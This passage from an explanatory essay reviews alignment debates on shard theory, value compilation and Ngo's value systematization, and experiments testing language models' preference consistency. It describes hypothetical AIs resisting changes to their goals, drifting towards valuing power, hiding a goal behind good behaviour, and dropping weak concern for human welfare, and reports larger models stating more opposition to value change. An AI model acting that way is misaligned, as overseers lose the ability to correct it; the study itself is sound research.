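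A critic replied that this argument confuses how an agent organises its goals with what those goals are. Training cannot distinguish between agents that behave alike, the critic said, so it might produce a clever agent whose single fixed goal merely correlates with reward. Kwa objected to Udell's plan for much the same reason. The critic also thought the argument was close to circular. If any agent that did not pursue the rewarded goal counted as proof that training had not been varied enough, the claim would amount to saying that selecting hard enough for an agent that pursues the rewarded goal produces one.

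Ruthenis agreed that he might have framed the argument badly, and offered another version. In a sufficiently varied environment, an agent can't store a response to every situation, so training has to give it some way of generating new ones. He expected this generator to rank above the shards and be able to override them. The critic thought it didn't need to, because the shards could use the generator as a tool in unfamiliar situations and then continue as before. Another commenter added that a collection of shards that succeeded in every training situation would receive no further correction either, so the existence of a stable design with one goal doesn't show that training will move towards it.

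When this commenter asked whether he meant only that varied training is one pressure among several, Ruthenis said yes. He had already allowed that the process might stop halfway, as it does in people. This weaker claim is much easier to defend, but developers can no longer conclude from it that a target value will be lost, only that some pressure may act against that value.

### Do shards lose control of the planner?

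Whether that pressure prevails depends on whether the shards or the planner control the agent. The first commenter on *Value Formation* did not see why shards would lose control to the planner, and thought it more likely that the planner grows out of the shards and continues to serve them. The commenter asked why a shard that values humans would ever support a plan in which people die.

Ruthenis replied that it wouldn't, but that in an advanced agent the shard's bids count for less than the planner's interpretation of the shard's goal. If the camper knows for certain that a particular forest has no predators, the old shard still triggers alarm, but he ignores it because he knows what the alarm is for and that it doesn't apply. An AI might dismiss the bids of its human-valuing shard in the same way. Ruthenis also expected the planner to exploit any flaw in that shard. If the shard valued people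 but gave little weight to their losing a thumb, and another shard favored that outcome, the planner might reconcile the two at people's expense. He therefore thought the shard would have to match human values perfectly, which removes most of the advantage that shard-based plans promised.

Another commenter asked why the planner wouldn't prevent compilation to protect the goals it was already pursuing. If it has inferred a goal from one shard and can see that compilation will replace that goal, it has a reason to stop compilation. Ruthenis answered that most planning is too short-sighted for this to happen. A planner working out how to escape certain death isn't considering how moral philosophy will later change the agent's fear of dying. Training might also establish the habit of compiling before the agent could resist it.

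Ruthenis admitted, though, that people sometimes resist compilation. Some are suspicious of abstract arguments for the greater good and refuse to give up a rule against killing. He suggested that developers could perhaps adjust the balance of power in an AI so that compilation stopped before it reached human welfare. This would preserve something like Udell's original hope, and Ruthenis called it promising at first glance.

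### Order, vetoes and the alternative

Ruthenis had been less hopeful about such protection in the post itself. He considered a shard that would absolutely forbid the planner to fold humanity into something more abstract, much as most people would refuse to replace a loved one with a "better" one. He wasn't sure this would work, and suspected that it would require enough control over the AI's mind for developers to align it perfectly anyway. The money-pump argument does little to support his case here, since such a rule need not expose the agent to a certain loss. He also thought shards that interfere with compilation were as likely to appear in AIs as in people. It is still unclear whether developers could create the right one and know that they had.

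The same shards can lead to different values, depending on which ones a person compiles first. Ruthenis imagined someone who enjoys looking at spiders and reading about them, but has a strong urge to flee when one is near. In a country with few spiders, this person combines the two pleasant interests into "I like spiders". After moving somewhere full of them, the person may decide to like spiders only from a distance, or may suppress the fear. Someone who had met spiders from the start might instead have concluded that they are kind of neat but unsettling.

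An AI whose network no longer changes might avoid some of this, because its derived values would not become new shards and it could undo its mistakes. But Ruthenis thought the vain man's problem would remain even if order made no difference. He concluded that developers probably could not choose initial shards that would reliably compile into something safe, and that any plan depending on this was doomed.

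This argument counts most against the hope that shards for human values will bargain successfully as an agent becomes superintelligent. It is weaker against Udell's one-page plan, because the model in that plan has to keep the target value only while researchers need its help. The plan still fails if compilation starts early, and Ruthenis expected it to start soon after the planner forms.

His alternative was to remove the learned values. Developers would train an AI until it had a planner, separate its shards from the planner and the world-model, and delete the shards, even though this would lose some know-how. They would then find a concept such as corrigibility in the world-model and connect the planner directly to it. The result would be a wrapper-mind whose fixed goal was to accept correction. Developers would have to do this almost as soon as the planner appeared, because a more capable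 agent could defeat any attempt to change its goals.

Ruthenis had not worked out whether the planner could direct itself without the shards. It might need some of the surrounding structure to set itself useful tasks. He says each shard is also a piece of the agent's knowledge about the world, so it is unclear how cleanly anyone could delete the values and leave the rest.

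## Do values merge without a drive to unify them, and do today's models show it?

In 2022 Ruthenis thought a capable agent would have a drive to compile its values into fewer, broader ones. In *Value systematization* (2023), Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, attributed a very similar process to a preference for simplicity. Ruthenis replied that he had since given up his own model, and that values could appear to merge without the agent replacing them.

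### Simplicity against conservatism

Ngo defined value systematization as an agent learning to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. He compared it to physicists learning to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Scientists balance a theory's simplicity against its fit to the data, but a new set of values has no data to fit. Ngo thought the agent would instead balance simplicity against conservatism, his term for keeping what it already cares about.

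Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start from much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and come to care mainly about maximising welfare. This gives them clear answers where other moral views are vague, but they have to accept some conclusions that most people reject. Ngo thought the theory therefore appealed mostly to people who care far more about simplicity than conservatism. Milder cases are more common, such as when a child's desire to win games grows into an adult's desire for large-scale achievement.

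People rarely feel the urge to systematize some of their preferences, such as their taste in food. Ngo warned against relying too much on moral examples when thinking about AI. A commenter suggested that the habit of systematizing might be strongest in educated Westerners, who learned it from science and then applied it to morality. If so, we can learn little about minds in general from utilitarians.

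Ngo expected some conservatism in neural networks because training makes small adjustments, so a network's representations of its values should change slowly. Developers may also build in conservatism, since a model whose core parts kept shifting would be unreliable. But small adjustments don't guarantee conservatism, because an agent could keep most of its goals while changing which of them it pursues for their own sake and which only as means to something else.

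Some of the pressure towards simplicity also comes from training, which tends to favour simple solutions. Developers strengthen this tendency with techniques such as weight decay, which penalises large connection strengths. Ngo pointed to grokking, in which a network that already does well on its training examples keeps training and becomes much better at new ones. The usual explanation is that the network has replaced a complicated solution with a simpler one. Ngo summed up his idea as "grokking values". He also imagined developers rewarding an AI for accurately describing its intentions before it acts, which might teach it to favour intentions that are quick to explain.

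Ngo suggested that an AI that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might come to value power over the world. One that values obedience and human morality might come to value doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions, which could be a good result. He worried that developers would find it hard to predict or detect which way an AI would go, especially if it systematized its values only after meeting a new situation. He compared this with a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning.

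A commenter found it more plausible that an AI would want power as a means to its other goals, as political movements do. Ngo answered that an AI's final goals are probably related to what training rewarded, and that training will probably reward gathering tools and resources.

### The opposite process, and doubts about extreme outcomes

Values can also become narrower, which Ngo called value concretization. Suppose an AI values acquiring resources, and its developers then train it further in settings where money is the only resource. Valuing money now earns as much reward as valuing resources in general. If the narrower value is also simpler to represent, the broader one may disappear.

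Pressure toward simplicity could help developers. An AI that behaves well only to advance a hidden goal may be more complicated than one that simply values behaving well, so training might remove the hidden goal if it rarely affects the AI's actions. But the same pressure could also remove a value that developers want to keep. Ngo considered an agent that has merged all its values except one. That value accounts for a disproportionate share of the agent's complexity, so dropping it would simplify the agent a lot. A value that developers want to keep might therefore be at risk even if it never merges with others.

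Eliezer Yudkowsky has described AIs that fill the universe with tiny molecular shapes of no value to anyone. Ngo saw these AIs as an extreme case of systematization and gave reasons to doubt that it would go that far. Such a goal would look alien to the agent's earlier self, so even a moderately conservative agent would hesitate to adopt it. Artificial networks also have more capacity and more data than brains, so they may not need to simplify as much. What counts as simple also depends on the concepts an agent already uses. A superintelligent AI would still have concepts at many scales, so "maximise power" might be quite a simple value for it, and "maximise human flourishing" might not be much more complicated.

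Ngo later wrote about why a superintelligent AI might want to make such shapes. In *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*, he said he was not arguing that the AI would have only one goal, and that his argument worked equally well if the AI had many.

He was sympathetic to shard theory but thought its supporters had missed how much systematization could change an agent's motives. Someone might begin by valuing honesty for its own sake, become a utilitarian, and start lying whenever it was useful. In shard terms, negotiation can produce coalitions that leave some shards with almost no power. That possibility challenges Udell's hope that shards for human values would bargain on humanity's behalf.

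### Why Ruthenis changed his mind

Ruthenis began his comment on *Value systematization* by rejecting explanations based on how neural networks train. He argued that people mostly systematize their values when they reason explicitly about morality, and that their brains don't train the way artificial networks do. That left the possibility that minds themselves want to systematize their values, but he could no longer see why an agent that values X, Y and Z for their own sake would rewrite itself to value W instead. He thought the agent might use W as a shortcut when it has to plan quickly, but would keep checking that the shortcut still served X, Y and Z.

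In *Value Formation* he had suggested that training might directly give the planner the task of unifying the agent's goals. In 2023 he still found this plausible, but highly convoluted and unnecessary given a simpler explanation.

His new explanation starts from the fact that an agent can model the world at several levels of detail. It can think about individual people, or about social groups, or about whole countries. Each higher level has fewer variables. When the agent plans at a higher level, it needs to know how good each high-level state would be for the things it cares about below. Simplifying Ruthenis's notation a little, the rule is:

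u′(h) = E[u(s) | h]

Here s is a detailed state of the world, u(s) is how much the agent values it, and h is a high-level state that leaves out most of the detail. The agent values h at E[u(s) | h], the average value of the detailed states that are possible given h, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose an agent cares equally about Alice and Bob, and counts one point for each of them who does well. If their country prospers, their chances of doing well are 0.9 and 0.8. If it doesn't, they are 0.5 and 0.4. The agent's expected score is therefore 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 points with prosperity and 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 without it. This gives the agent a good reason to promote prosperity, and it may spend most of its time doing so. An observer might then think that the agent's feelings for two people have merged into a concern for the whole country.

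Now suppose both of them emigrate, and their chances become 0.7 and 0.6 whether or not the old country prospers, so prosperity and stagnation are worth 1.3 points each. If Ruthenis is right, the agent stops caring about the country's prosperity, because prosperity only mattered for Alice and Bob. If the agent has systematized its values as Ngo described, it may have come to value prosperity for its own sake and go on promoting it.

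Ruthenis thought people often forget which of their values are only means, though an ideal agent would always remember. Someone who spends years thinking about whole societies, for example, may start to value a large-scale goal for its own sake and drift from deontology, a morality of rules and duties, towards utilitarianism. Ruthenis explained concretization as the same translation running from higher levels to lower ones.

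### Do old values make enough sense to keep?

Ngo agreed that modelling the world in levels is closely related to systematization, but he doubted that the lower levels stay unchanged. For example, people before Darwin noticed that organisms were well suited to their surroundings, but their idea of this was mixed up with theology, and evolutionary theory changed the idea itself. He thought values were often just as unclear. A rule against lying may not specify what counts as a lie, and two moral rules can conflict without either having clear priority. An agent can keep such values and accept the gaps, or adopt simpler values that fill them.

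Ruthenis pointed out that people do choose when their rules conflict. He modelled each rule as a utility function, with the agent picking the action that has the highest total utility. Ngo replied that this doesn't solve the problem, because the choice now depends on the exact numbers in each function, and nothing in the original rules determines those numbers.

Ruthenis and Ngo also argued about an agent that wants a gear in a machine to turn once a minute. Ruthenis said that learning what the gear does for the machine gives the agent no reason to change its mind. Ngo imagined a gear that repairs itself by constantly replacing its atoms. It might then be unclear what counts as the same gear, and the agent might find it simpler to care about whichever gear moves the piston. To Ruthenis, this looked like an agent learning what it had valued all along. He accepted that Ngo had described something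 real, but thought it mattered less than translation because it requires a preference for simplicity strong enough to override the values it simplifies. He noted that if nothing restrained this preference, the agent would end up with no values at all.

Wei Dai, who has written about AI alignment and decision theory, asked why gaps and conflicts need fixing at all, since people often follow whichever value feels stronger at the moment. Dai suggested other reasons why people simplify their morality: they have to state their values briefly to reason about them explicitly, moral philosophers gain status from simple theories that match many intuitions, and simple values are easier to display to one's community. Dai wasn't sure how any of this applied to AI, though the need to state values briefly might well affect a model that reasons in words.

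Another commenter on *Value systematization* noted that an agent can settle a conflict between values by adding an exception, such as "in this situation, honesty wins". Chess experts seem to learn this way, with their rules becoming more detailed and gaining more exceptions as they improve. An agent could therefore become more consistent while its values became more complicated.

### What the change means for the 2022 argument

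Ruthenis did not discuss Udell's plan in this exchange, but his new view seems to weaken his case against it. The agent in his earlier example gave up x to protect the sum r. On the new view, an agent that really values x and y treats r only as a shortcut and lets r change when the shortcut stops working. A value for human welfare would survive in the same way.

But the translation rule needs a u to start from, and a young agent's shards may not provide one. The planner in *Value Formation* has to infer u, and could infer the wrong one, or one that is too broad, before any translation happens. So the new view protects a target value only once the agent holds it as a fairly clear goal. Udell's plan would have to get the model to that point, and his two conjectures about training don't cover how to do that.

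### Bargaining among shards

Turner expected many agents with shards to end up maximising expected utility by a different route. In a discussion with Wei Dai, he imagined an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds. If it daydreams about dogs at work, it may end up with fewer diamonds and less time and money for dogs. A policy that avoided this would serve both shards better, so an agent able to modify itself would tend to adopt one. Turner thought the agent would reject any utility function that it could foresee conflicting with its shards, such as one that led it to fill the universe with tiny imitations of dogs and diamonds.

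This makes the agent's trade-offs consistent and leaves both values in place. Dai still worried that the shards might not be clever enough to choose a good utility function, and that competition might force them to choose before they were ready. Even a function that suited the AI's shards perfectly could be bad for people, whose values differ from the shards'.

How much a weak shard gets also depends on the form of the deal. Suppose a shard for human welfare and another shard want the same resource, and the agent maximises a weighted sum of their satisfaction, with a weight of 0.1 for human welfare and 0.9 for the other shard. If every unit of the resource adds the same amount of satisfaction, the other shard gets everything. If satisfaction instead grows with the square root of a shard's share, human welfare gets about 1.2%. Udell was counting on human welfare getting at least a small share,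 which happens only in the second case.

Ngo raised a similar problem for two agents that merge and have to divide a cake. They might want the merged agent to treat them fairly, but a weighted average of their utilities doesn't include fairness. They could toss a coin to decide whose interests come first. But an agent that maximises expected utility can't prefer the toss to both of its possible results, and the loser would have a reason to back out. Ngo took this as a hint that expected utility maximisation might be the wrong ideal for an agent made of parts.

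A shard that other shards always outweigh might not survive. In his exchange with Ngo, Ruthenis described a psychopath who loves money and power and would also get a slight thrill from killing someone in public. The thrill would never be worth the money and power he would lose, so he trains himself out of the urge and saves the effort of considering it. His behaviour stays the same. An agent could drop a weak concern for human welfare for the same reason, before reaching a situation where it would have mattered.

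### Tests on language models

Researchers have tested whether language models make consistent choices, which bears on only one of the three meanings of "one goal". In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, and fitted a utility function to the answers. More capable models had more consistent preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled preferences formed a cycle like the tea drinker's. The utility of a gamble, as fitted to a model's choices, was also closer to the average utility of its possible results in more capable models. These models were more opposed to having their values changed in future, which looks like Ngo's conservatism, at least in what they say.

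These results suggest that models' stated trade-offs become more consistent with scale. They don't show that values have merged, since a utility function fitted to hundreds of outcomes can contain any number of separate values. For example, Turner's agent would do very well on this test because it has settled on a compromise between dogs and diamonds, though it still values both.

Even the consistency of models' preferences may depend on how researchers ask about them. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models' apparent preferences shifted with small changes in question format. They also challenged Mazeika and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. That experiment made the model choose between two options, and the apparent ranking depended heavily on the model having no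 way to say it was indifferent.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, examined models' mistakes rather than their stated preferences. The researchers gave models the same task many times and divided their errors into bias, which is consistent across attempts, and variance, which changes between attempts. They defined incoherence as the share of error due to variance. Across the tasks and models they tested, failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. The effect of scale varied, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones.

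This is evidence against the idea that current models fail mainly by steadily pursuing a wrong goal through a long task. But incoherence is variance as a share of total error, so it can rise while a model improves. If bias falls from 0.30 to 0.02 and variance from 0.10 to 0.08, total error drops from 0.40 to 0.10 while incoherence rises from 25% to 80%. It is also hard to infer much from random mistakes about how many values a model has, because an agent with one simple goal can pursue it clumsily and an agent with many values can make the same compromise between them every time.

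To test for merging, researchers would need a situation where the old values conflict with the broader one that might have replaced them. They could train a model to value two things that both serve a wider purpose, then put it in a situation where those things no longer serve that purpose. If the model gives up the two things for the wider purpose, that would be evidence of systematization. If it keeps the two things and drops the wider purpose, as the agent in the emigration example does, Ruthenis's later view would fit better.
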